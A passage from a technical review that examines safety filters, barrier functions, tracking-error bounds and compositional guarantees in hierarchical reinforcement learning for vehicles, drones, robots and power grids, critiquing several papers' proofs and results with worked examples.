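*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) tested barrier functions in simulated traffic with 15 to 40 cars on five road layouts. Each car's high level chooses one of five skills: cruise, speed up, slow down, change lane to the left, or change lane to the right. The low level carries out the skill by solving a quadratic program at every step. The program's constraints keep the car away from nearby vehicles and inside the road edges.

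Between 93% and 99% of the cars reached their destinations. With the best competing method, the figure was 85% on a roundabout and only 11% at a tollgate. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced the low level with one that had no barrier functions, the success rate fell to 14% at an intersection and to zero elsewhere.

Their safety theorem shows only that the cars are safe if they satisfy the barrier constraints, and the proof assumes that they do. A car between two others and a road edge has to satisfy several constraints using only steering and acceleration, and the theorem doesn't show that it can. The constraints also rely on a simplified model of the car. In narrower lanes, success at the intersection fell from 97% to 90%. Some cars got stuck while changing lanes, and others hit the road edge, which the constraints should have prevented.

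The low level learns part of the constraint. It can adjust $\alpha$ and the size and shape of the safety region around another vehicle, as long as the values stay positive and do not exceed a fixed upper limit. The barrier condition protects only the region the low level currently uses, so a policy that learned to make this region very small could satisfy the condition and still drive too close. A fixed minimum size would guard against this.

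Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether the high level matters by replacing the trained one with one that chose skills at random. Success fell from 99% to 65% at a bottleneck, from 99% to 68% on the roundabout, and by 5 to 11 percentage points on the other three layouts. If the filter worked perfectly, random choices would slow the cars or leave them stuck, but would never cause a crash. The success rate doesn't show whether this held, because it counts both crashes and timeouts as failures. A separate crash rate for the random high level would be the most useful addition.

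### Steering along the constraint

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the quadratic program with a direct formula. The high level gives each robot a nearby subgoal every eight steps, and a fixed low-level controller moves the robot towards it while avoiding collisions.

The controller writes each constraint as $h(s)\le0$ and adds a slack variable $\mu\ge0$ that measures the remaining margin. The robot is safe as long as

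$$c=h(s)+\mu=0 .$$

The set of points where this equation holds is the constraint manifold. To stay on it, the controller chooses the physical action $u_s$ together with a virtual action $u_\mu$ that changes the margin at the rate $\alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u_s\\u_\mu\end{pmatrix}=-J^\dagger\psi-\lambda J^\dagger c+B\,u_{\text{ref}} .$$

The matrix $J$ describes how the two actions change $c$, and $J^\dagger$ is its pseudoinverse, which gives the smallest actions that produce a desired change. The first term cancels $\psi$, the change in $c$ that would happen without control. The second corrects small numerical errors. The third keeps the part of the requested action $u_{\text{ref}}$ that leaves $c$ unchanged.

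For the braking vehicle, $h=v^2/2-d$, so at 3 m and 2 m/s the margin $\mu$ is 1 m. With $\alpha(\mu)=\mu$, keeping $c$ at zero requires

$$2u_s+u_\mu=-2 .$$

If the high level commands a constant speed, $u_{\text{ref}}$ is zero and the formula returns the smallest solution, $u_s=-0.8$ and $u_\mu=-0.4$. The vehicle brakes at 0.8 m/s² while its margin shrinks by 0.4 m/s. As the margin approaches zero, $\alpha(\mu)$ does too, so the virtual action loses its effect and braking approaches the full 1 m/s².

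This calculation is much faster than solving a quadratic program. Guo and colleagues estimate that training takes 9.4 hours with the formula and 137 hours with a barrier-function program on the same hardware.

They prove that robots that start safely will stay safe under several conditions. The actuators must be able to deliver the action that the formula requires. A robot must not be at the limit of more constraints than it has controls, which means at most two for a robot that moves in two dimensions. Each robot must also know the positions and velocities of its neighbours, and the proof treats time as continuous. Even exact positions and velocities may not be enough. The safety distance includes a stopping distance that depends on how fast two robots approach each other, so its rate of change also depends on the neighbour's current acceleration.

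In six simulated tasks, 98.6% to 99.9% of robots stayed safe for the whole run. Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to discrete time steps, errors in estimating neighbours' states, moments with too many active constraints, and the choice to have each robot consider only its three nearest neighbours or obstacles. Because these percentages count robots, the share of runs with a failure can be higher. In the least safe task, which had three robots per run, 1.4% of robots were unsafe, so between 1.4% and 4.3% of runs contained an unsafe robot.

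They also ran the same filter without the learned high level, so that each robot simply headed for its final goal.

| Task | Unsafe robots, simple / learned high level | Success, simple / learned high level |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 2.4% / 0.2% | 49% / 87% |
| Reach assigned goals | 1.2% / 0.3% | 71% / 72% |
| Form a line | 3.1% / 0.3% | 48% / 86% |
| Reach goals, bicycle steering | 2.8% / 1.4% | 55% / 65% |
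| Drones, simplified dynamics | 0.4% / 0.2% | 43% / 94% |
| Drones, full dynamics | 1.4% / 0.1% | 95% / 99% |

Safety depended on the high level even with the filter. In the middle column, the failure rate was about twice as high with the simple high level in two tasks and more than ten times as high in three. The filter still prevented most failures, since between 26% and 68% of robots were unsafe without it. A good high level probably helps by keeping robots away from the crowded situations in which the proof's assumptions fail. A badly trained high level could therefore make the system less safe, even with the filter.

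### A one-step check on a power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) gives the weakest of the three guarantees. Its learned high level either disconnects one power line or does nothing. A shield, another name for a safety filter, simulates the grid one step ahead. If an action would load a line above 98% of its limit, the shield replaces it with doing nothing.

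The results don't support Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety at run time regardless of the policy. The test below began with a forced line outage and lasted up to 200 steps. A peak load above 1 means a line exceeded its limit.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
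| Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield helped the single policy survive three times as long, but the average peak load was still 14% above the limit. One likely reason is that the shield checks the requested action but not the do-nothing action that replaces it, which may also overload a line. The shield may also miss overloads that build up gradually, because it looks only one step ahead. An outage can also put the grid in a state from which no available action is safe, and the safety argument covers only systems that start in a safe set.

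The hierarchical controller stayed well within the limit, but the shield issued only one veto every four episodes, so it can't explain much of this. On a much larger grid, an unshielded single policy also survived all 200 steps, with an average peak load of 0.88 versus 0.87 for the shielded hierarchy. Malik's preprint also warrants some caution because it still contains a drafting note about missing figures, and one passage says that the shield searches for the nearest safe action instead of doing nothing.

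### What a filter costs

A filter can keep a system safe by preventing it from finishing its task. In the simulation with simplified drones, the filter and the simple high level kept 99.6% of drones safe, but only 43% reached their goals. In the task with bicycle steering, adding the filter to the simple controller raised the share of safe robots from 61% to 97% but lowered success from 59% to 55%. Robots often got stuck because each one avoided its neighbours without a plan for which should go first. The learned high level in Guo and colleagues' system mostly solves this problem, and it seems sensible to use the high level for coordination and the filter for safety.

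Actuator limits can leave a filter without a solution even when the system is safe. For example, a designer might build the barrier condition for the vehicle from the distance $d$ alone. Acceleration doesn't affect distance immediately, so the designer would need a higher-order barrier function, which applies the same kind of limit twice. With both rates set to 1 per second, the condition is

$$u\ \le\ d-2v .$$

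At 2.5 m from the wall and 2 m/s, this requires the vehicle to brake at 1.5 m/s², more than its brakes can deliver. The program then has no solution. Full braking would still stop the vehicle within 2 m, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will stop in time. A designer can avoid the problem by using smaller rates, which make the vehicle slow down earlier.

Model error is most dangerous for filters that intervene as little as possible. Suppose the brakes deliver only 0.8 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². The filter that braked at 0.44 m/s² left the vehicle exactly enough room to stop with perfect brakes, so with the weaker brakes it hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. The filter that braked fully from the start would have stopped in time. If the designer allows for the weaker brakes in advance, the first filter only needs to brake at 0.57 m/s² in the first second. The correction is small in this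 example, but the designer has to know how weak the brakes can be. A command filter must also allow for tracking error.

Some machines have no simple fallback. A car can usually stop, but a running robot with all its feet in the air can't push against anything, and it may need several well-placed steps before it can stand still. The filter then has to plan those steps or restrict the robot to gaits with a known recovery maneuver.

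A filter also does not account for dangers that the designer left out of its constraints. The vehicle's filter prevents a collision with the wall, but full braking could injure a standing passenger or cause a rear-end collision. Learning can make such omissions more serious, because a learner rewarded for speed will tend to find the fastest permitted behaviour, even if it is dangerous in a way that no constraint covers. Guo and colleagues consider their method less suitable for tasks such as handling objects, where contact is necessary and keeping a minimum distance is not enough.

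### Learning with a filter in place

The clearest benefit for learning is that the check protects the system before the policy is any good. Guo and colleagues' robots were almost always safe throughout training, while competing methods were often unsafe early on. Ahmad and colleagues report success rates close to 100% from the start, and their system needed 300,000 training iterations, compared with a million for the other methods.

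A reliable filter would also remove the main obstacle to black-box tuning on real hardware. Safe Bayesian optimisation has to predict whether each new parameter setting is safe, which limits it to a handful of parameters. A filter doesn't need this prediction because it checks each action just before the system takes it. In principle, CMA-ES could tune a gait network with 2,000 parameters on a real robot without a fall, if the designer could build a valid filter.

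The disadvantage is that a policy may learn to rely on the filter. When the braking vehicle is 3 m from the wall, "hold speed" and "brake" produce the same motion, because the filter turns the first command into the second. Both earn the same reward, so training does not favor braking. If an engineer later removes the filter or replaces it with a weaker one, the vehicle will crash whenever the policy commands it to hold speed at that distance.

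A small penalty for each intervention breaks this tie. The learner then maximises

$$r-w\,\lVert g-g_{\text{safe}}\rVert ,$$

where $g_{\text{safe}}$ is the command that the filter allows and $w$ is a weight. A badly chosen $w$ may slow learning or make the policy timid, but it can't cause a violation because the filter still enforces the constraint. This is a much better use of a penalty than relying on it for safety.

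A designer could instead train the policy without a filter and add one afterwards. The policy then encounters interventions it never experienced in training, and its plans may depend on commands that the filter rejects. In Malik's outage test, the shield vetoed about one in seven of the single policy's actions. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) used a small drone to study three changes to training that address this problem: filtering the actions, penalising corrections, and starting episodes only from states that the filter can keep safe. They argue that a controller trained this way learns to account for the filter and performs better with it.

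In theory, a filter need not reduce the best achievable return. Suppose it accepts every command after which the system can still stay safe. It then never changes the commands of the best safe policy, and any other policy becomes safe once it runs through the filter. If $F(\pi)$ is policy $\pi$ with the filter applied,

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_r\big(F(\pi)\big)=\max_{\pi\ \text{safe}}\ J_r(\pi).$$

Real filters are stricter than this because they need margins for model error. If a vehicle's task is to stop 0.5 m from a wall and its filter keeps it at least 1 m away, it can't complete the task however long it trains. The equation also doesn't show whether a learner will find the best policy.

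A fixed filter can at least make it easier for the high level to learn. Guo and colleagues note that their low level has no learned parameters, so the high level's commands have the same effects throughout training. They conclude that standard algorithms keep their usual convergence guarantees. This seems somewhat optimistic, because all the robots learn at the same time, so each still has to adapt to the others' changing behaviour.

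Designers can measure how much a policy relies on its filter by recording each intervention together with the state and the command. A policy that triggers the filter often in one kind of state probably hasn't learned to handle it, even if its score for the whole trial is excellent.

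## Does a guarantee proved for one level carry over to the whole system?

A guarantee for one level carries over to the whole system only if the tracking error between the levels is also bounded. Several proofs bound this error, some probabilistically and some in the worst case. All of them require conditions on the commands or the low-level controller that ordinary training doesn't enforce.

### From a simplified drone to a real one

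Rabiei and colleagues train their drone's high-level policy in a simplified model where the drone reaches every commanded tilt instantly. Suppose the policy is $(1-\delta)$-safe in that model. They prove that on the full drone, where tilting takes time, it stays safe for a whole episode with probability at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L\,(e_0+\beta D)}{1-\alpha}.$$

The example values below illustrate the formula and are not measurements of the drone.

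| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta$ | Limit on the probability of a violation in the simplified model | 0.025 |
| $L$ | How strongly a tilt error changes the probabilities of the next position and velocity | 0.5 |
| $e_0$ | Expected tracking error at the start | 0 |
| $\alpha$ | Share of the tracking error that remains after one step | 0.8 |
| $\beta$ | Share of each change in the command that becomes new tracking error | 0.1 |
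| $D$ | Total expected change in the command over the episode | 2 |

With these values, the bound is $1-0.025-0.5=0.475$, so a policy that is 97.5% safe in the simplified model is guaranteed only to be at least 47.5% safe on the full drone. If $D$ is 4, the bound is −0.025, which every policy meets because a probability can't be negative.

The proof has five steps:

1. The expected tracking error satisfies $e_t\le\alpha e_{t-1}+\beta d_t$, where $d_t$ is the expected change in the command at step $t$.
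2. Each new error shrinks by a factor of $\alpha$ per step, so over the episode it adds at most $1+\alpha+\alpha^2+\dots=1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original size. The errors therefore add up to at most $(e_0+\beta D)/(1-\alpha)$.
3. If the actual tilt matched the command, the drone would move exactly as in the simplified model. With an expected error of $e_t$, the probability of any outcome of the next step differs by at most $Le_t$ on average.
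4. These differences add up over the episode, so the probability of a violation rises by at most $L$ times the total error.
5. In the simplified model that probability is at most $\delta$, by the union bound.

Rabiei and colleagues' version of step 3 contains an error. They define the difference between the models as a worst case over all states and commands, but then bound it by the average tracking error, which can't bound a worst case. Defining the difference as an average over episodes from the start, as in the sketch above, repairs the proof without changing the result.

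The theorem also assumes that the drone's position and velocity don't affect how it tilts. This is reasonable for a drone in open air but not for a walking robot, because how well its legs follow a gait depends on how its body is moving.

### Why the bound is so loose

Even gentle flying weakens the guarantee considerably. Suppose a level drone tilts 10° forwards to speed up, then 10° backwards to brake, and then levels out. Its command changes by 40° in total, or 0.7 radians. With the example values, this one manoeuvre lowers the guarantee by 17 percentage points. The proof counts every difference between the two models as a possible violation, even when the drone is many metres from its limit.

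The value of $L$ may be an even bigger problem. It limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models assign to the same event. Without noise, any tilt error is certain to change the next state. The distance is then 1 however small the error, so no finite $L$ exists. Rabiei and colleagues note that their assumption holds for systems with Gaussian noise, but the equations of their simulated drone contain no noise, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their test.

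With noise, $L$ is finite but can be large. It grows as the air gets calmer, so the guarantee weakens even though the drone becomes easier to control. In one step of 0.05 seconds, a tilt error of one radian changes the drone's horizontal speed by about 0.49 m/s. For $L$ to be 0.5, random gusts would have to change that speed with a standard deviation of about 0.4 m/s per step, as in a violent storm. If the standard deviation is only 0.01 m/s, $L$ is about 20, and the bound becomes useless once the command has changed by a total of about 6°.

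Rabiei and colleagues suggest making up for the loss by training with a stricter limit in the simplified model. This can recover at most $\delta$. In the example, it would raise the guarantee from 47.5% to 50%.

### The drone test

The test varied how well the low-level controller tracked the commanded tilt. The controller's natural frequency, which determines how quickly it responds, ranged from 2 to 12 rad/s. At 2 rad/s the response takes roughly half a second, during which ten commands are issued, and at 12 rad/s it takes less than a tenth of a second. The damping ratio, which determines how well the controller suppresses oscillation, ranged from 0.2 to 1.

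For each combination, Rabiei and colleagues flew the simulated drone from 100 starting conditions. It started level, at least 1 m from its position limit, with a speed of up to 1 m/s in each direction. Failures occurred only when the natural frequency was at most 5 rad/s and the damping ratio at most 0.6. The average tracking error was also highest in that region.

These results support the theorem's main conclusion that better tracking makes the transfer safer. They don't test the bound, because Rabiei and colleagues give no values of $L$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ or $D$ for the drone. By the $3/n$ rule, 100 clean flights per controller are also slightly too few to confirm the 2.5% target.

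### What training leaves unenforced

The training rule divides the number of unsafe steps by the episode length, so it allows 12.5 unsafe steps in a 500-step episode instead of 0.025. Replacing $\delta$ with 12.5 makes the bound −11.5, even if the tracking is perfect.

A designer can correct this by removing the division, or by lowering the limit per step to $0.025/500=0.00005$. Training then becomes harder, because the limit allows only one unsafe step in 40 episodes, so most small batches of episodes will contain none. It may be easier to test the finished policy in the simplified model. About 120 new episodes without a violation would establish $\delta=0.025$ with 95% confidence. The theorem doesn't depend on how the policy was trained, so this test would also work for a policy produced by black-box tuning.

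Controlling $D$ is more difficult. A finite $D$ always exists because the permitted tilts are limited, but it can be very large. A policy that switches between −0.3 and 0.3 radians at every step changes its command by about 300 radians in 500 steps, and the drone's reward doesn't discourage this. A penalty on changes would help, but like other penalties it wouldn't guarantee a limit.

A rate limiter between the two levels would guarantee that $D$ stays below 2 over 500 steps if it let the command change by at most 0.004 radians per step, or about 4.6° per second. The drone would then need more than four seconds to go from a forward tilt of 10° to a backward tilt of 10°, and it would keep accelerating forward for the first half of that time. A limiter this strict could cause the violation it is meant to prevent, so the policy would at least have to train with it in place.

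$D$ also depends on the low-level controller. If the drone responds slowly, it strays from its intended path and the policy sends more corrections, so the value of $D$ measured in the simplified model may be too low. Rabiei and colleagues found it hard to separate the effects of changing commands and poor tracking, and they leave enforcing a limit on $D$ to future work.

### Enlarging obstacles by the worst tracking error

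With a worst-case bound on the tracking error, there is no need to know how much the commands change on average. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) plans with a simple model and enlarges every obstacle by the largest tracking error the real machine could make, so that the machine avoids the real obstacles as long as the plan avoids the enlarged ones.

The error bound comes from solving a game between two players in advance. One player moves the planned point and chooses disturbances such as wind to make the error as large as possible. The other controls the machine and tries to keep the error small. The solution gives both the bound and a safety controller that enforces it. During operation, the machine can use any controller while the error is well below the bound, but it has to switch to the safety controller when the error gets close to the bound.

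Suppose the planned point moves along a line at up to 1 m/s, and the vehicle following it can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². If the point suddenly reverses at full speed, the vehicle needs one second to match its new velocity, and their relative position changes by 1 m in that time. A vehicle that was exactly on the point would end up 1 m away. A vehicle that was trailing by 0.5 m would end up 0.5 m on the other side, so the best possible bound on the tracking error is 0.5 m. In general the bound is $v^2/a$, where $v$ is the planning speed and $a$ is the available acceleration. Doubling the speed to 2 m/s raises the bound to 2 m.

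The bound reduces the space the planner can use. If it is 0.5 m, the planner treats any gap narrower than 1 m as closed, even if the vehicle would usually get through safely.

The overview *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) notes that FaSTrack also works with other planners. In its example, a drone model with ten state variables follows a path from a planner that grows a tree of random points. A learned high level could supply the path instead. The error bound would still hold, because the calculation assumes the worst possible plan, as long as the commanded point moved no faster than the planning model allows. A subgoal that jumps 3 m would break this condition and immediately create a 3 m error. A learned policy is also not guaranteed to avoid the enlarged obstacles, so a separate check would have to reject commands that enter them.

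Solving the game exactly becomes impractical for machines with many state variables. *Certified Hierarchical Planning and Tracking* (Li, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the tracking controller and the error bound together. The learning process uses an SMT solver, a program that can prove a mathematical statement or find a counterexample to it.

### Tracking a safe velocity

Barrier functions can also give a worst-case guarantee without a full model of the machine. *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems* (Molnar, Cosner and colleagues, 2021) applies the barrier condition only to the commanded velocity. For a vehicle at distance $d$ from a wall, the condition limits the commanded speed to $\nu d$, so the limit falls to zero at the wall. The high level can request any speed, and the condition reduces the request if it exceeds the limit.

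They prove that the vehicle never hits the wall if its tracking error shrinks at a rate $\lambda$ that is greater than $\nu$, and if it starts with enough room. If its initial speed exceeds the safe speed by $e_0$, it needs a distance of at least

$$d_0\ \ge\ \frac{e_0}{\lambda-\nu}.$$

For example, suppose a vehicle is 3 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, with $\nu=0.5$ per second. The safe speed is 1.5 m/s, so $e_0$ is 0.5 m/s. With $\lambda=1$ per second, the vehicle needs 1 m, so the proof covers it. With $\lambda=0.6$ per second, it would need 5 m, which is more than the 3 m available, so the proof would not cover it.

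The theorem requires the tracking error to keep shrinking even while the command changes, and simple controllers don't achieve this. Suppose the vehicle accelerates or brakes in proportion to its speed error, with a gain of 1 per second. It starts 3 m from the wall at exactly the safe speed of 1.5 m/s. As it approaches, the safe speed falls and the vehicle lags behind, so its distance from the wall is

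$$d(t)=3\,e^{-t/2}\cos(t/2).$$

It hits the wall after 3.1 seconds at about 0.3 m/s, even though the gain is twice $\nu$. This controller needs a gain of at least $4\nu$ to avoid overshooting. Molnar and colleagues' simulation of a robot moving between two obstacles fits this rule. With a gain of 1, the robot avoided the obstacles at $\nu=0.1$ and 0.2 but not at 0.5 or 1.

A better controller anticipates the fall in safe speed, but this requires a more detailed model of the machine. Molnar and colleagues prove a weaker result for the simple controller, that the vehicle can pass the limit only by an amount that depends on the size of the disturbance. A designer who can estimate this amount can set the limit further from the wall.

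Molnar and colleagues also tested the method on a racing drone and a four-legged robot, with $\nu=0.2$ and known obstacle positions, and both robots reached their goals safely. They attribute this to the theorem but don't report a measured $\lambda$ for either robot, so the tests don't show that the theorem's conditions held. A later extension to machines with limited actuators has the same weakness. In *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models*, Molnar and Ames (2023) state that their result depends on ideal exponential tracking.

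*Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) allows the two levels to influence each other, whereas Rabiei and colleagues allow influence in one direction only. Its proof requires a safety margin in the simplified model's barrier condition, a low level that is fast enough, and a smooth high-level policy, which rules out a policy that switches abruptly between gaits. The faster the low level, the more starting states the guarantee covers.

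de Sa and Ames (2026), in *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, ask when any such guarantee can exist. Suppose that the simplified model's motion is also a possible motion of the full system, and that at the edge of the safe set this motion always points inwards. They prove that the full system then has a corresponding safe set exactly when it returns to the simplified one after small disturbances. No minimum tracking speed is necessary. But the theorem doesn't construct the larger set or give its size, so a designer could know that a safe set exists without knowing whether the robot is in it.

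### Combining the success rates of skills

A high level that chooses between skills needs a different kind of proof, one that combines the skills' success probabilities. In *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Neary, Verginis and colleagues (2021) divide a task into subtasks and set a target success probability for each. They prove that if every learned skill meets its target, the whole system meets the target for the overall task.

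Suppose a robot has to finish a task safely with a probability of at least 95% and needs two skills in sequence. A target of 97.5% for each skill is enough, since $0.975^2\approx0.951$. If training gets the first skill to only 96%, the second must reach 99%. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary and Topcu, 2023) describes a method that automatically adjusts the targets this way and then continues training.

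Multiplying the two skills' success probabilities is valid only if the second skill meets its target from every state in which the first can finish, not just on average. If the first skill usually leaves the robot upright but sometimes leaves it leaning, the second may meet its target on average yet fail often from the leaning position.

*Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to a building with several rooms. The designer supplies a map, and the system learns low-level policies for leaving a room in each direction while avoiding moving opponents. When the robot enters a room, a planner chooses the exit. The planner has to track which door the robot came through, because an exit may be safe to reach from one door but dangerous to reach from another.

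Delgrange and colleagues compute the planner from a small model of the map, in which each state is a doorway and each transition probability is the success value of a room policy. A short route through two rooms with success rates of 95% each succeeds about 90% of the time. A longer route through five rooms at 99% each succeeds about 95% of the time, so the planner chooses the longer one. The calculation remains small even if the rooms are complex.

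The success values come from a simplified model of each room, which the system learns along with the policies. Let $\ell$ be the average total variation distance between the next states that this model predicts and those that actually occur. If $V$ is the true success value of a policy and $\hat V$ the predicted one, then

$$|V-\hat V|\ \le\ \frac{\ell N}{1-\gamma},$$

where $N$ is the average episode length and $\gamma$ the discount factor. Delgrange and colleagues estimate $\ell$ from simulated steps and obtain a "probably approximately correct" guarantee, which means that the estimate is close to the true value with high probability. They used a margin of 0.01 and a confidence of 95%.

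The resulting guarantee is correct but too loose to be informative. The estimates of $\ell$ were between 0.32 and 0.78, and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so the bound would be at least 32 even with an episode length of 1, although two success values can never differ by more than 1. For a useful bound of 0.1 with episodes of 100 steps, $\ell$ would have to be at most 0.00001.

The measured results are therefore better evidence than the bound. Delgrange and colleagues tested the system in a grid world and in the video game Doom. The values in the last two columns are discounted, so they are lower than the success rates.

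| Environment | Success rate | Predicted value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 9 rooms, 1 life | 55% | 0.138 | 0.075 |
| Grid, 9 rooms, 3 lives | 70% | 0.434 | 0.010 |
| Grid, 25 rooms, 5 lives | 57% | 0.346 | 0.008 |
| Grid, 49 rooms, 7 lives | 3% | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 |
| Doom, 8 opponents | 89% | 0.242 | 0.234 |
| Doom, 20 opponents | 39% | 0.087 | 0.069 |

The predictions for Doom were close, even when the number of opponents rose from 8 to 20 without retraining. In the grid world, the predictions were too high by a factor of about 2 with 9 rooms and one life, and by a factor of about 760 with 49 rooms. Delgrange and colleagues call the grid predictions consistent with the results, which seems generous. With three lives, the robot still reached its goal in 70% of runs, so it probably took much longer than predicted.

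Another difficulty is that a robot trained in each room separately may enter a room in states that were rare in training. Delgrange and colleagues prove that the guarantees still combine if training can reach every state that the robot visits in the full building. But their bound for the full building contains a constant whose size they don't give, so it can't certify a particular success rate.

### Replacing the calculated planner with a tuned one

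A designer might keep the room policies but replace the calculated planner with one tuned from whole-trial scores. The guarantee for each room policy would still hold, because it concerns only that room. The guarantee for the whole building might not, depending on what kind of planner the tuning produces.

If the tuned planner is still a table that assigns an exit to each entrance, the designer can still calculate its success value, because the small model can evaluate any such table and the theorem that combines the rooms applies to all of them. However, the designer has no guarantee that the tuned planner is the best available. It may also send the robot through different doors, so the designer has to check again that training covered the states the robot will visit.

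If the tuned planner is a neural network that responds to camera images or switches exits halfway through a room, its choices depend on information that the small model doesn't contain. The designer can then no longer calculate the overall success rate from the rooms' success rates. Switching exits mid-room also invalidates the room policy's guarantee, which covers only complete journeys from an entrance to an exit. The designer then has to test the whole system, using the $3/n$ rule to calculate how many trials that takes.

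The framework of Neary and colleagues has a similar limit. A skill's target applies only when the skill starts in a state it was designed for, and a tuned planner may learn to start it in other states if this usually scores well. A check between the levels could block skills from starting outside their permitted states.

A calculated planner is also easier to update. If wear reduces one room policy's success rate from 99% to 90%, the designer can enter the new figure and recalculate the route immediately. A tuned planner needs new trials, some of which may fail in the room that has become dangerous.
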